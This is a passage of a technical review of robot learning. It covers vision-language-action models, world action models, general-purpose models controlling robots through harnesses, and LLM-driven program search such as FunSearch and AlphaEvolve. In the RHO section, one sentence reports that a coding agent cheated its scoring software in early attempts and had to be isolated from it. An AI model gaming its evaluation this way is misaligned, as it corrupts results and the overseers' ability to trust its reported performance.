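The benchmark LIBERO-PRO tests for this shortcut by naming a different object in a familiar scene. On its four sets of such tasks, π0 never succeeded, and π0.5, which uses insulation, succeeded at most 1% of the time. When the objects had moved but the instruction was unchanged, π0.5 succeeded 8% to 38% of the time. These results are much weaker than the company's own tests in homes would suggest, though the robots, training data and tasks were different.

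Xu and colleagues address the shortcut by training the action module on images and movements before adding language. Their best version succeeded in 12% to 62% of tasks with changed instructions. In a separate pick-and-place test, they added the two remedies to the same design one at a time.

| Training | Unfamiliar objects | Unfamiliar containers |
|---|---|---|
| Neither remedy | 56% | 66% |
| Insulation only | 58% | 40% |
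| Insulation and action pretraining | 74% | 90% |
| Action pretraining only | 84% | 92% |

Insulation alone barely improved results with objects and worsened results with containers. Once the action module had learned to produce movements, letting its gradients reach the vision-language model did no harm in these two tests. The damage that Driess and colleagues observed may therefore come mainly from starting with an untrained module.

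Adapting a finished VLA to a particular job can cause further losses of old knowledge. *PriorVLA* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2026) kept a frozen copy of π0.5's action module alongside a trainable copy. It also froze most of the vision-language model but let the vision encoder change, which fits Zhang and colleagues' findings. With 50 demonstrations per task, the success rate in altered scenes was 53%, compared with 42% for ordinary fine-tuning. The gain fell to 6 points with much more data, and it disappeared in familiar scenes.

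### Starting from video

Captions and questions about photographs contain little information about how things move. *World action models* start from a network trained to generate video, and learn to predict both what the camera will see next and what the robot should do. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) contrasts them with VLAs, which start with knowledge of language and objects but learn about physics only from robot movements. World action models already have knowledge of how scenes change, but their video network has not learned to reason about language. Some generate images of the future while the robot is working, and others only during training (*EgoStudy*, 2026).

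*ZimaBlue* (2026) measured how much video helps one such model. The robot attempted tasks that were absent from all its training data, with the following results:

| Training data | Success |
|---|---|
| 300 hours from the target robot | 36.1% |
| Plus other robots, 6,000 hours | 46.1% |
| Plus 60,000 hours of video | 66.9% |
| Plus 120,000 hours of video | 77.8% |

Most of the video was first-person and had no record of movements, so it would have been hard to train a standard VLA on it. More data usually also means more training computation, which may explain part of the gain. Video pretraining also helped in an earlier ablation of a model called GR-1. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (He and Xu, 2026) reports that it raised GR-1's average in Calvin's unfamiliar scene from 2.40 completed tasks to 3.06.

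Predicting video is slow, which is a problem when a robot has to react to a slipping cup. ZimaBlue uses a model with five billion parameters to follow the scene and a module one-tenth that size to produce movements from the larger model's latest representations. Together with other changes, this shortened the control cycle from 450 milliseconds to 33.

World action models have not clearly overtaken VLAs. On the RoboCasa365 benchmark, ZimaBlue came second to Xiaomi-Robotics-1, a VLA whose developers used 100,000 hours of data from real robots. *CogACT2* (Liang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a deliberately simple VLA with 2.4 billion parameters and no video model. It scored 94.6% on LIBERO-Plus after training on about 9,800 hours of robot demonstrations, plus recordings of human hands and still images that software converted into examples of movement. These systems differ in data, size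 and design, so we cannot tell from their scores which starting point is better.

Video models can also lose the links they have learned between language and video, which, according to *SWAM* (2026), they must preserve when they learn to predict movements. Training on detailed descriptions of each manipulation helped maintain those links and improved control with unfamiliar objects and backgrounds.

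### Starting from physical data

The company Generalist AI relies on recordings of physical work. Its *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* argues that robotics had borrowed its knowledge of objects and language from vision-language models but had not found a way to scale up training on physical interaction. TagTeam's *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability* explains that the company collects such data by giving people wearable pincers that record what the wearers see and the small movements they make.

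Generalist AI's *GEN-1* says that the company trained the model from scratch on half a million hours of real-world data. Robotics & Automation News (2026) reports the company's figures for certain tasks: 99% success, against about 64% for its previous system, after roughly one hour of data from the robot used. The company had also redesigned the model, so the improvement can't be credited to data alone. The company also says that GEN-1 does not solve all tasks.

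The next version, GEN-1.5, can learn a task from one example without any change to its weights. According to Generalist AI's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, the model keeps 30 seconds of video and sensor readings in its input and produces movements at 100 steps per second. When a person's recorded demonstration is added to this input as a prompt, the model controls the robot to do the same task. Language models can similarly pick up a pattern from an example in the prompt, and Generalist AI reports that it did not explicitly train the model for this ability. gmagazine gives the company's average success rate as 59% over ten simple tasks, rising to 83% after ten small updates to the weights using five minutes of data per task.

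GEN-1 seriously challenges the idea that a capable robot policy has to begin with a web-trained model. But it was trained on half a million hours of physical experience, more than a thousand times the mobile-robot data in π0.5, though π0.5 also learned from other robots. Web training may be most valuable as a substitute for physical experience that few groups can afford to collect.

### How well the studies isolate the cause

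In a census of 185 papers on robot learning, He and Xu graded the evidence for one central claim from each paper. Of the 185 claims, 45 were about transferring web knowledge to robots.

| Best comparison behind the claim | Web-to-robot claims |
|---|---|
| No comparison | 1 |
| Versions that differed in several ways | 14 |
| Versions that differed only in the transferred component | 26 |
| The same, with the number of trials and the spread of results | 4 |

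Of the 45 claims, 30 (67%) had a comparison that isolated the transferred component. The share was 78% for all 185 claims and 95% for those about transfer between tasks. The grades measure how well a comparison was controlled, not how large or realistic the effect was, so a simulated experiment can get the top grade. One person did the main grading, and He and Xu don't present the selected papers as representative of the field. The survey covers work up to November 2026, but the grading covers only work up to July.

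The lack of information about spread is a practical problem because robot trials are slow and often few. If a policy's true success rate is 60%, ten independent trials will show a rate of 40% or lower, or 80% or higher, about one time in three. Flow matching adds more variation because it generates each movement from random noise. When Zhang and colleagues ran π0 repeatedly from the same starting conditions, its success rate varied by as much as 20 percentage points in either direction.

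In the papers they collected, He and Xu found no independent replication of any of the 185 claims. They count a study as a replication only if a group that shares no authors with the original paper repeats the same comparison under closely similar conditions, so a test on a new task or robot doesn't qualify. By that standard, the experiments of Zhang and colleagues support RT-2's finding about pretraining but do not replicate it.

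Most of the success rates for complete systems also come from the groups that built them. Outside groups have had access to some models, including π0.5, which LIBERO-PRO tested. Access widened on October 13, 2026, when Physical Intelligence opened a beta service that lets customers fine-tune its latest models and run them on their own robots.

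## Tests of general-purpose models at the controls of robots

A general-purpose model can control a robot without any training on robot movements if a harness converts its text into motion. Some harnesses handle nearly all the physical control, so the model only picks from a list of ready-made skills, while others do so little that the model has to specify each movement of the hand. Researchers have tested both extremes and several designs in between, and the same model can look capable or incapable depending on the harness.

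### Choosing from a list of skills

Asked for help with a spilled drink, a language model may suggest a vacuum cleaner, even if the robot has none. Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, avoided such answers by limiting the model to skills that the robot had already learned. Their system, SayCan, scores every skill by multiplying two probabilities:

score = P(skill is the right next step | request) × P(skill will succeed | current situation).

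The language model, PaLM, scores each skill by how likely its description is to be the next line of the plan. A separate network scores each skill using images from the robot's camera. Ahn and colleagues trained this network by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 when a skill worked and 0 when it failed, so its score estimates the skill's chance of success.

Suppose someone has spilled a drink and the robot cannot see a sponge. With invented numbers, the choice might look like this:

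| Skill | Right next step | Chance of success | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the sponge | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| Find a sponge | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.270 |
| Go to the trash can | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.048 |

Guided by the language model alone, the robot would try to pick up a sponge that isn't there. Multiplying the two scores favors finding a sponge first, as in a real example on the project page for *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*. The robot carries out the highest-scoring skill, the harness adds it to the plan, and the scoring starts again. With the sponge in view, the chance of picking it up might rise to 0.85, and that skill would score highest. The process ends when "done" scores highest.

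Google Research's online demonstration, *PaLM-SayCan*, gives the scores for a longer request for a drink and a snack after a workout. At first, "find a water" scores 1.00 and "find an apple" scores 0.19. Once the robot has delivered the water, "find an apple" scores 1.00.

In a mock kitchen, SayCan chose a correct plan for 84% of 101 requests and completed 74%. In a real office kitchen, the figures were 81% and 60%. Without the estimates of success, the share of correct plans in the mock kitchen fell to 67%. The drop was largest, from 64% to 18%, for the 11 requests that depended on the current situation, such as whether the robot was already holding a can.

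The robot in SayCan also performed better with a stronger language model. When Ahn and colleagues replaced the 540-billion-parameter PaLM with the 137-billion-parameter FLAN, correct plans fell to 70% and completed requests to 61%. By contrast, a stronger vision-language model did not reliably produce a better vision-language-action model in the *VLM4VLA* experiments. A likely reason for the difference is that SayCan uses the language model only for planning and does not change its weights, so its general ability carries over directly.

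Good planning doesn't improve a robot's physical skills. After Ahn and colleagues added skills for opening and closing drawers, SayCan planned all 21 test requests correctly but completed 33% of them.

### Writing robot programs

SayCan can use only the skills on its list. If none of them moves an object "a bit to the right", the language model has no way to request that movement. Liang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Code as Policies*, had the model write a Python program instead. Their prompt listed functions for locating and moving objects and gave a few examples of requests with matching programs. A program in this style could move a milk carton past a carton of juice:

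```python
# move the milk right, 5 cm at a time, until it is past the juice
while get_pos("milk")[0] <= get_pos("juice")[0]:
    x, y = get_pos("milk")
    put_at("milk", (x + 0.05, y))
```

The loop checks the carton's position after every move, so the robot can respond to what has happened without calling the language model again.

Liang, Huang and colleagues tested the method on simulated blocks and bowls. They compared it with CLIPort, a policy trained on 30,000 demonstrations, and with a language model that planned in words. The planner could not attempt the spatial tasks, such as placing blocks in a diagonal line, because they require exact coordinates.

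| Task | CLIPort | Plan in words | Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several steps, familiar instructions and objects | 78.8% | 86.4% | 97.2% |
| Several steps, unfamiliar | 0% | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| Spatial, familiar | 97.3% | – | 89.3% |
| Spatial, unfamiliar | about 0% | – | 62.0% |

The programs generalized far better than the trained policy, but they relied on functions that handled the hardest physical steps. A single call to a function like `put_at` can locate a carton, choose a grasp, plan a path and release the carton in the right place.

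In *CaP-X*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured how much the models depend on such functions. They gave 12 models seven simulated tasks, such as stacking cubes or passing an object between two arms, with 100 trials of each task per condition. In the easiest condition, the models had high-level functions and perfect information about where everything was. In the hardest, they had no examples and only basic components, such as a function that calculates the joint angles for a given hand position. Average success fell with each reduction in help.

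Human experts given the same basic components wrote programs that succeeded 88.5% of the time, and no model matched them in one attempt. The humans had an advantage, because they ran and debugged their programs before the test. Models did better when they could revise their code after seeing error messages and printed values. Adding camera images to this feedback lowered their success rate, but adding a written description of what had changed in the scene raised it. Fu and colleagues suggest that models have had little training in reasoning about code and images of physical work together.

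Their best system, CaP-Agent0, combines written descriptions with repeated attempts, several models and a library of reusable functions. It needs no robot training, but it may call language models 66 times in one trial. *RHO* (Elmaaroufi, Svegliato and colleagues, 2026) reports that CaP-Agent0 succeeded in 68.3% of trials on the seven tasks, compared with 24% for a single attempt without this support.

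RHO does that work before the robot starts. A coding agent repeatedly edits a folder of control programs, runs them in simulation and studies the failures. The system keeps any version that does best on at least one test case, since a version that is poor overall may contain the solution to a difficult task. The finished programs run without calling a language model, and they succeeded in 490 of 700 trials, or 70.0%. That is only about 12 more successes than CaP-Agent0 had, a difference that could be due to chance, but RHO did it without rewriting its code during the trials.

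On six sets of altered tasks from LIBERO-PRO, RHO succeeded 45.0% of the time, CaP-Agent0 18.2% and the VLA π0.5 12.8%. RHO had practiced in the LIBERO simulator and received rewards there, and CaP-Agent0 had not, so the result shows the value of preparation as well as of writing programs. The coding agent cheated in early attempts, so Elmaaroufi and colleagues had to isolate it from the scoring software.

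### "Claude plays robotics"

*Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic study, tested 12 general-purpose models on many robot bodies. The simulated ones included a four-legged Unitree Go2 with 12 joints, a humanoid Unitree G1 with 29, a Franka Panda arm with seven, and simple machines such as a pendulum. The study also used a physical Go2.

The models controlled these bodies through four kinds of interface:

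| Interface | What the model does | Example of results |
|---|---|---|
| Direct control | Chooses each force or small movement | The best model completed 5.5% of arm tasks |
| Code | Writes a Python program that controls the robot | Several models balanced the Go2 for nearly two seconds |
| Reinforcement learning | Designs the reward and training for a new policy | Usually worse than code on the simple machines |
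| Existing policy | Gives commands to a trained policy or corrects its movements | Models completed simple navigation tasks |

The overall score averages normalized results across all bodies and tasks except navigation with an existing walking policy. It ranged from 0.115 for Claude Opus 4 to 0.389 for Claude Mythos Preview. The score combines measures such as balancing time and task completion, so 0.389 does not mean that Mythos Preview completed 39% of the tasks.

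Newer models usually did better. On the simple machines, their first attempts were rarely much better than those of older models, so most of the improvement came from learning between attempts. To check that the models were not just recalling well-known exercises, the group invented a pinball-like game in which flippers keep a ball in the air. Later Claude models also did better than earlier ones at this game when they could write code, but all the models did poorly when they controlled the flippers directly. No model got the humanoid to stand up from the floor.

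The models were too slow to control a legged robot directly, which takes about 83 commands per second. They produced one every 2.5 to 5 seconds, even without step-by-step reasoning. Berman and colleagues therefore paused the simulator while the models prepared commands for the legged robots and simple machines, so the results for these show what the models could do if they were hundreds of times faster. The simulator kept running for the arm, which can wait safely between movements.

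The arm tasks came from the LIBERO benchmark and included putting a plate on a stove. Models received camera images and force readings and replied with seven numbers that specified the next movement of the hand and gripper. Each model had 200 trials, and success rates ranged from 0 to 5.5%. Newer models often reached or touched the right object before failing.

Giving the models a simple cursor made a large difference. They could move it over the image from the gripper's camera and read off which object it was on and how far away that object was. With the cursor, Mythos Preview succeeded in 16 of 50 trials (32%) across ten of the tasks, up from 3 (6%) without it. Depth maps, in which color indicates distance, had little effect on the arm tasks. Similarly, a compass reading helped every model that steered the four-legged robot, while most changes to the camera image did not.

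These results suggest that the models often understood the scene but could not extract the measurement they needed. The models also made more basic mistakes in trials with the physical Go2. Grok 4.1 Fast saw its target reflected in a glass door and steered the robot toward the door until someone stopped it. No model completed a full loop of the office corridors.

### Supervising a VLA

Berman and colleagues also had the models supervise MolmoAct, a VLA. At each step, MolmoAct proposed a movement and the general-purpose model accepted, edited or replaced it. The models succeeded far more often on the 40 LIBERO tasks this way than they did alone, but every combination did substantially worse than MolmoAct without a supervisor.

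A supervisor can rescue an attempt that would have failed, but it can also spoil one that would have succeeded. If *v* is the VLA's success rate on its own, *d* the share of successful attempts that the supervisor spoils and *r* the share of failures that it rescues, then

success = *v*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *v*)*r*.

Suppose the VLA alone succeeds 90% of the time, and the supervisor spoils 20% of the attempts that would have succeeded and rescues 30% of those that would have failed. The success rate falls to 0.90 × 0.80 + 0.10 × 0.30 = 75%. With a VLA this good, the supervisor helps only if its rescue rate is more than nine times its spoiling rate. On a task where the VLA always fails, the same supervisor raises the success rate from 0 to 30%.

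Mythos Preview, the strongest model overall in the study, did worse than Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on the familiar tasks because it overrode MolmoAct too often. The researchers then created three tasks that MolmoAct never completed on its own. Several models had some success on these, and Mythos Preview solved a significant portion. Its readiness to override MolmoAct may have helped it on these new tasks.

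When supervising MolmoAct, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 accepted its proposals about as often on the new tasks as on the familiar ones, which suggests that they could not tell when it was failing. Opus 4.5 and 4.6 accepted most proposals on familiar tasks and far fewer on new ones. The evidence is limited because each model had only 36 trials on the new tasks and the group chose tasks on which supervision could not lower the VLA's score.

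### GPT-6 Astra without a robot policy

Zhou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control*, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra more control over the robot. Their harness contains no vision-language-action model (VLA) and no ready-made skills such as grasping. The model looks at camera images and specifies how far each hand should move and turn and how wide its gripper should open. A conventional controller works out the joint movements, then returns new images and the remaining error. The model can also look back at earlier images.

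The October 2026 study covered 164 tasks from five benchmarks, mostly with 10 or 20 trials each. The table compares the results with those of policies trained on robot data.

| Benchmark | Main challenge | GPT-6 Astra | A trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Plus | Altered household scenes | 83.5% | 85.5% (StarVLA-π) |
| RoboTwin 2.0 | Two-armed tasks | 76.0% | 66.8% (OpenWAM-α) |
| UniVTAC | Touch and insertion | 72.5% | 62.9% (FTP-1) |
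| RoboDojo | Memory, precision and long tasks | 26.9% | 19.3% (DM0.5) |
| RoboCasa GR1 | Hands with fingers | 19.0% | 60.5% (OpenWAM-α) |

A general-purpose model matched or beat specialized policies on four of the five benchmarks. It fell far behind on the other, where the robot had fingers instead of a gripper, perhaps because it had to coordinate many more joints and points of contact.

Zhou and colleagues describe these results as "zero-shot" because they did not train the model on the tasks. But its input included demonstrations with video frames, written steps and recorded movements. For UniVTAC, they also supplied force readings and exact depth maps. In the simulations, the model could use a simulator check to find out whether it had completed the task and keep trying if it had not. A robot in an ordinary kitchen would have to determine this without that check.

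The group measured the effect of some of this help in separate ablations on smaller sets of tasks.

| Ablation | Information supplied | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Depth, 40 trials each | Camera images only | 47.5% |
| | Plus camera position and lens data | 60.0% |
| | Plus camera data and the model's own depth estimates | 62.5% |
| | Images plus an exact depth map | 67.5% |
| | Images plus a tool giving the 3D position of any chosen point | 60.0% |
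| Demonstrations, 50 trials each | None | 64% |
| | First and last video frames | 46% |
| | Sequence of video frames | 64% |
| | Written steps | 78% |
| | Video, written steps and recorded movements | 86% |
| Touch, 100 trials each | Camera images only | 14% |
| | Plus touch-sensor images | 30% |
| | Plus force readings as text | 50% |
| | Plus both | 48% |

The clearest results concern touch. GPT-6 Astra used touch information much better when the force was written as a number than when the same contact was shown as a sensor image, and adding the image to the text did not help further. In one task, the model interpreted a sharp rise in force as a sign that a bottle had hit something, backed away, corrected the angle and tried again.

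Demonstrations helped most when they included written steps or recorded movements. Without a demonstration, the model repeatedly tried to grasp a mug from above, although a microwave door was in the way. After seeing recorded movements, it turned the arm and reached the mug from another direction. The demonstrations showed the same task in a slightly different scene, so these trials test how well the model adapts an example, but not whether it can do an entirely new task.

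The depth results are less certain. Exact depth maps raised success by 20 percentage points, but that is only eight more successful trials. The results for the depth map and the point-by-point tool differed by three trials.

### Understanding a task and carrying it out

GPT-6 Astra was better at working out what to do than at doing it. It chose the right symbol to complete an equation and a sensible move in tic-tac-toe, but it had trouble inserting a key or keeping a bottle over a cup while pouring. Zhou and colleagues found a success rate of 73% on tasks that depended on understanding instructions and 36% on tasks that depended on precision.

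Part of this difference comes from the mix of benchmarks. Tasks with fingered hands, on which the model did badly, make up almost half of the precision trials but none of the understanding trials. The difference remains in each of the other four benchmarks but is smaller, between 14 and 29 percentage points.

To examine the problem more closely, the group created LIBERO-GeoMotion, where the goals are easy to understand but the movements are hard. The robot may have to turn a long bar to fit it through a narrow gap, or place a book upright in a slot. GPT-6 Astra completed 4 of 36 scenes without demonstrations and 18 with them, but even with demonstrations it failed every time it had to put a package in a drawer and close the drawer.

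Many failures happened because the model did not foresee how one movement would affect the next. It opened a drawer that then blocked its path to the bowl it was supposed to put inside. It knocked over a vase while carrying a mango toward its target.

The same weakness appeared on a real two-armed robot. The group tested each of five tasks five times without a demonstration and five times with a single example of a similar task.

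| Task | No demonstration | One demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Put a block in a bowl | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Grasp a mango beside a peach | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Insert a block into a tight cup | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Pour objects from a cup into a drawer | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Swap fruit and vegetables on a shelf | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| All tasks | 10 of 25 (40%) | 20 of 25 (80%) |

The mango was longer than the gripper's maximum opening, so the robot had to grasp it across its short side while avoiding the peach. One demonstration was often enough for the model to find a workable angle. The overall improvement is unlikely to be due to chance, but five trials are too few to give a reliable success rate for any one task. Failures could also cause damage, as when the robot knocked over the shelf.

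A harness can help a model foresee such problems. In *World Action Agent* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a vision-language model previews each movement before the robot makes it. The software draws a transparent robot in the proposed position and checks whether the arm can get there, and the model can revise the proposal any number of times. The system succeeded in 75.6% of its LIBERO-PRO trials. Besides the preview, it had written procedures and reference images, which other models had prepared from one expert demonstration for each of 90 different tasks.

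### What the model and the interface each changed

In Anthropic's study, the best model completed 5.5% of LIBERO tasks by direct control. Three months later, GPT-6 Astra completed 83.5% of similar tasks from LIBERO-Plus, also without a robot policy. The conditions were very different, so these results don't establish a fifteenfold improvement in the models.

| | "Claude plays robotics" | GPT-6 Astra study |
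|---|---|---|
| Command | Next small movement of the hand | Target for the hand, reached over several control steps |
| Spatial information | Camera images | Camera images, camera data and the model's written depth estimates |
| Examples | Fixed prompt with details of the task | Demonstrations of the task |
| Trials | 200 per model | 400 |

Demonstrations and camera data explain only part of the gap. With camera images alone, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 47.5% of trials on four LIBERO-Plus tasks that the group chose for their difficulty. The closest figure from the other study may be Mythos Preview's 32% with the cursor, though on different tasks. The rest of the gap could come from a better model, commands that suit it better, or the ability to ask the simulator whether the task was complete. Neither group ran the other's leading model in its own harness, so the results don't show how much each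 of these contributed.

Comparisons within each study are more informative. With the same interfaces, newer Claude models were better at reaching and grasping objects and learned more from failed attempts. With the same model, the cursor added 26 percentage points for Mythos Preview, providing force readings as text added 36 for GPT-6 Astra, and one demonstration added 40 on the real robot. A good interface can therefore matter as much as several generations of models, at least on tasks a model can almost do already.

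The best interface also depends on the model. Older Claude models did better when a written description replaced the camera image, but Opus 4.6 and 4.7 did slightly worse, evidently because they could extract useful details from the image that the description left out. Adding depth information did little for the Claude models but seemed to help GPT-6 Astra.

Training can also teach a model to use an interface. Zhang, Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, on records of their harness in use. Its success rate on tasks unlike those in the records rose from 1.7% to 43.3%, while the harness stayed the same.

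Direct control is slow through all of these interfaces. GPT-6 Astra took an average of 7.8 minutes per attempt on LIBERO-Plus and 28 minutes on RoboDojo, around ten times as long as the trained StarVLA policies. In the ablations on LIBERO-Plus, it typically used more than a million tokens per attempt. A robot can wait several minutes before putting a block in a bowl, but for quick movements such as catching a falling cup, a general-purpose model currently has to write a program in advance or hand control to a trained policy.

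## Results from systems that search for programs with a language model

RHO, the system that rewrote robot control programs and tested them in simulation, uses a method that also works outside robotics. A language model proposes programs, an automatic checker runs and scores them, and the system adds the best ones to the model's input as material for the next attempts. Since 2023, such systems have set records in mathematics and on ARC-AGI, a benchmark of visual puzzles. Several studies from 2026 examine how much of this success comes from the search itself.

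### One round of the loop

An ARC-AGI puzzle gives a few pairs of colored grids and asks for the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. In this invented pair, 0 stands for black, 1 for blue and 2 for red:

```
1 0 0         0 0 2
1 1 0   -->   0 2 2
0 0 0         0 0 0
```

The rule is to mirror the grid from left to right and turn blue into red. Suppose the model's first three programs apply simpler rules. The checker counts how many of the nine cells each program gets right.

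| Program | Output, row by row | Correct cells |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror the grid | 001, 011, 000 | 6 |
| Turn blue into red | 200, 220, 000 | 5 |
| Enlarge the blue shape | None (the program crashes) | – |

The system drops the program that crashed and puts the other two in the next prompt with their scores. The model can now combine them:

```python
def rule(grid):
    return [[2 if cell == 1 else cell for cell in reversed(row)]
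            for row in grid]
```

This program gets all nine cells right. A program that ignored its input and always printed the second grid would too, so the checker also runs each program on the other pairs. The system then applies the best program to a new grid whose answer it doesn't have.

Repeated sampling is a simpler method in which the model writes every program from the puzzle alone, without feedback, and the system keeps the one that scores best. Feedback helps only if a partial score leads the model toward the solution. Counting correct cells is a rough guide, since a program that turned the whole grid black would also get six right.

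### FunSearch

FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system from 2023, produced the first discoveries made with a language model on established open problems, according to Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*. Its best-known result concerns cap sets. A cap set is a collection of lists of *n* numbers, each 0, 1 or 2, in which no three lists add up to a multiple of 3 in every position. For *n* = 2, the lists 00, 01, 10 and 11 form a cap set. If 22 were added, the collection would no longer be a cap set, because 00, 11 and 22 add up to 3 in both positions.

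For *n* = 8, there are 6,561 lists, and the largest known cap set had 496. A larger one is hard to find but easy to check. For each pair of lists in the set, only one other list would complete a forbidden triple, so the checker confirms that list is absent. A set of 512 lists has 130,816 pairs, which a computer can check almost instantly. The score is the size of the set.

The researchers supplied a program skeleton that ranks all the lists by priority, then goes down the ranking and adds each list that doesn't break the rule. The model wrote only the function that sets the priorities. The starting version of this function gave every list a priority of 0. Each prompt contained two earlier versions, the worse one first, followed by the heading of a third for the model to complete.

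FunSearch kept the working programs in several separate populations, called islands. Every four hours it erased the weaker half of the islands and restarted each erased island from the best program of a surviving one. This gave promising programs more time without letting one early success take over the search.

FunSearch found a cap set of 512 lists after trying about a million programs. Only 4 of 140 runs reached that size. If each run used about a million programs, the system tried about 35 million programs for each success.

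People contributed to a related result on how fast the largest cap sets grow as *n* increases. Mathematicians knew that the capacity, which measures this growth, was between 2.2180 and 2.756. A FunSearch program raised the lower limit to 2.2184. The researchers then read the program, noticed that it treated groups of positions symmetrically, and restricted the search to symmetric solutions. That raised the limit to 2.2202, so about four-fifths of the improvement came after they had interpreted the program.

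FunSearch also wrote rules for packing items into bins as they arrive. A standard rule puts each item in the fullest bin that has room. FunSearch's rules did this only when the fit was very tight, which avoided leaving small gaps that later items were unlikely to fill. On simulated sets of 100,000 items, much larger than the sets FunSearch had learned from, its rule used 0.03% more bins than a theoretical minimum, compared with 3.79% for the standard rule.

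Romera-Paredes and colleagues ran their ablations on a search for a set of 3,003 vectors, which is used to build large cap sets. The complete system found the set in 2 of 5 runs. With one earlier program in the prompt instead of two, it succeeded once. It never succeeded without the skeleton, without feeding programs back, or with a single island. Five runs are too few to rank the components by successes alone, but removing the skeleton or the feedback reduced the average size of the sets most.

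In another test, the researchers replaced the language model with random edits from a handwritten list. Even after 50 million programs, no run came within 240 vectors of the target. StarCoder, an open language model, also missed the full set but came close enough to improve on the earlier capacity limit. The search therefore needed a language model, but not an especially good one. Romera-Paredes and colleagues describe its role modestly as "a source of diverse (syntactically correct) programs with occasionally interesting ideas".

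### AlphaEvolve and its successors

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's next system, an agent that edits whole files of up to hundreds of lines, in any programming language. The agent uses a fast model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, for most proposals and the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro for occasional better ones. It needs only thousands of proposals, where FunSearch needed millions, so the checker can use up to about 100 hours of computing on each. The checker runs easy tests first and drops programs that fail them.

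AlphaEvolve's most famous result is a faster way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices (square tables of numbers). The usual method takes 64 multiplications. Strassen's method from 1969 takes 49, and AlphaEvolve found one that takes 48 and works for complex numbers. Unlike earlier methods with fewer than 49, it can be extended to larger matrices, because each entry can itself be a matrix. Applying it twice multiplies 16 × 16 matrices with 48² = 2,304 multiplications instead of Strassen's 49² = 2,401.

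The model improved a numerical search program, which then found the 48 multiplications. The checker ran each version of the program from several random starting points and scored it by the fewest multiplications it reached and how often it reached that number. The checker also rounded the numbers in each solution to whole or half numbers so that the method would be exact.

On more than 50 mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known result about 75% of the time and beat it about 20% of the time. Many of the improvements were small. In 11 dimensions, for example, it fitted 593 equal spheres around a central one, where the record had been 592.

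Google also used the system to improve its own computing. A short formula for assigning jobs to machines recovered 0.7% of the company's computing resources on average, and a faster matrix routine cut the training time of its Gemini models by 1%. These gains are easier to interpret than a benchmark score, because Google measured the scheduling formula in its data centers after adopting it.

In ablations, AlphaEvolve did worse on matrix multiplication and the sphere problem when the researchers stopped feeding programs back to the model or removed background information from the prompt. It also did worse on matrix multiplication when it used only a small model, whereas FunSearch had gained nothing from larger models.

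Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, applied AlphaEvolve to 67 problems and reported its failures as well as its successes. AlphaEvolve rediscovered the best known solution in most cases and improved on it in several. It did best when small changes to a program produced small changes in the score, and sometimes did poorly otherwise. Each program usually had a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to search for a better solution, so one call to the model could start a search through millions of candidates. Much of the computation behind these results was ordinary search, run by programs the model had written.

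On one fairly simple problem, the cheaper of two models beat the published record for a few dollars, though it needed about twice as many calls as the other model. On a harder problem, it failed to find the most elaborate constructions.

Other groups have built open versions of AlphaEvolve, including OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports matching or beating AlphaEvolve's published results on 5 of 9 problems. Google now offers AlphaEvolve to customers, and Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve* recommends it for code that already works but could perform better on a measurable criterion.

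### Evolution and repeated sampling at equal cost

These successors let researchers test the search method separately from the model. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) ran ShinkaEvolve and two simpler methods on nine of AlphaEvolve's problems, with a budget of $20 each and Gemini 2.5 models for all three. One simpler method, repeated sampling, matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems. The other, which showed the model a random selection of earlier working programs without favoring the best, matched or beat it on six. The group could afford only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, so a few of these results might change if repeated.

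Many comparisons let each method generate the same number of programs, but evolutionary search uses more tokens per program because its prompts contain earlier programs. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, measured this in 600 runs of three evolutionary systems on five tasks. Each program took 16,000 to 39,000 tokens with evolution and 4,000 to 6,000 with repeated sampling. A comparison with equal numbers of programs therefore gave evolution about six times as many tokens.

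When both methods had the same number of tokens, evolution's lead was 5% or less in 12 of 15 combinations of system and task, including one where sampling was slightly ahead. In the other three, all on the Heilbronn problem, evolution led by 23–28%. The goal of that problem is to arrange points so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible, and editing a good program kept improving the result. Evolution's scores were still rising when the samples ran out, so more samples might have widened its lead.

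The ranking of evolutionary systems also depends on how many runs each one gets. *Evolution or Illusion?* (2026), by the same group, reports a task on which the system that looked worst after one run was the best after forty.

In *Is Evolution Worth Its Tokens?*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) measured the value of feedback separately from that of an archive, the store of earlier programs that evolutionary systems draw on. They gave several methods 600,000 tokens of Claude Sonnet 4.6, worth about $4, for each of 40 programming contest problems. They published their predictions in advance.

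| Method | What the model works from | Programs tested per problem | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | The problem only | 96 | 1,426 |
| ShinkaEvolve | A program plus others from an archive | 27 | 1,402 |
| One long chain of revisions | Its best and latest programs, with test results | 36 | 1,458 |
| Short chains, each from scratch | Its best and latest programs, with test results | 54 | 1,560 |
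| Short chains, usually from the best program so far | The same, plus short notes | 41 | 1,542 |

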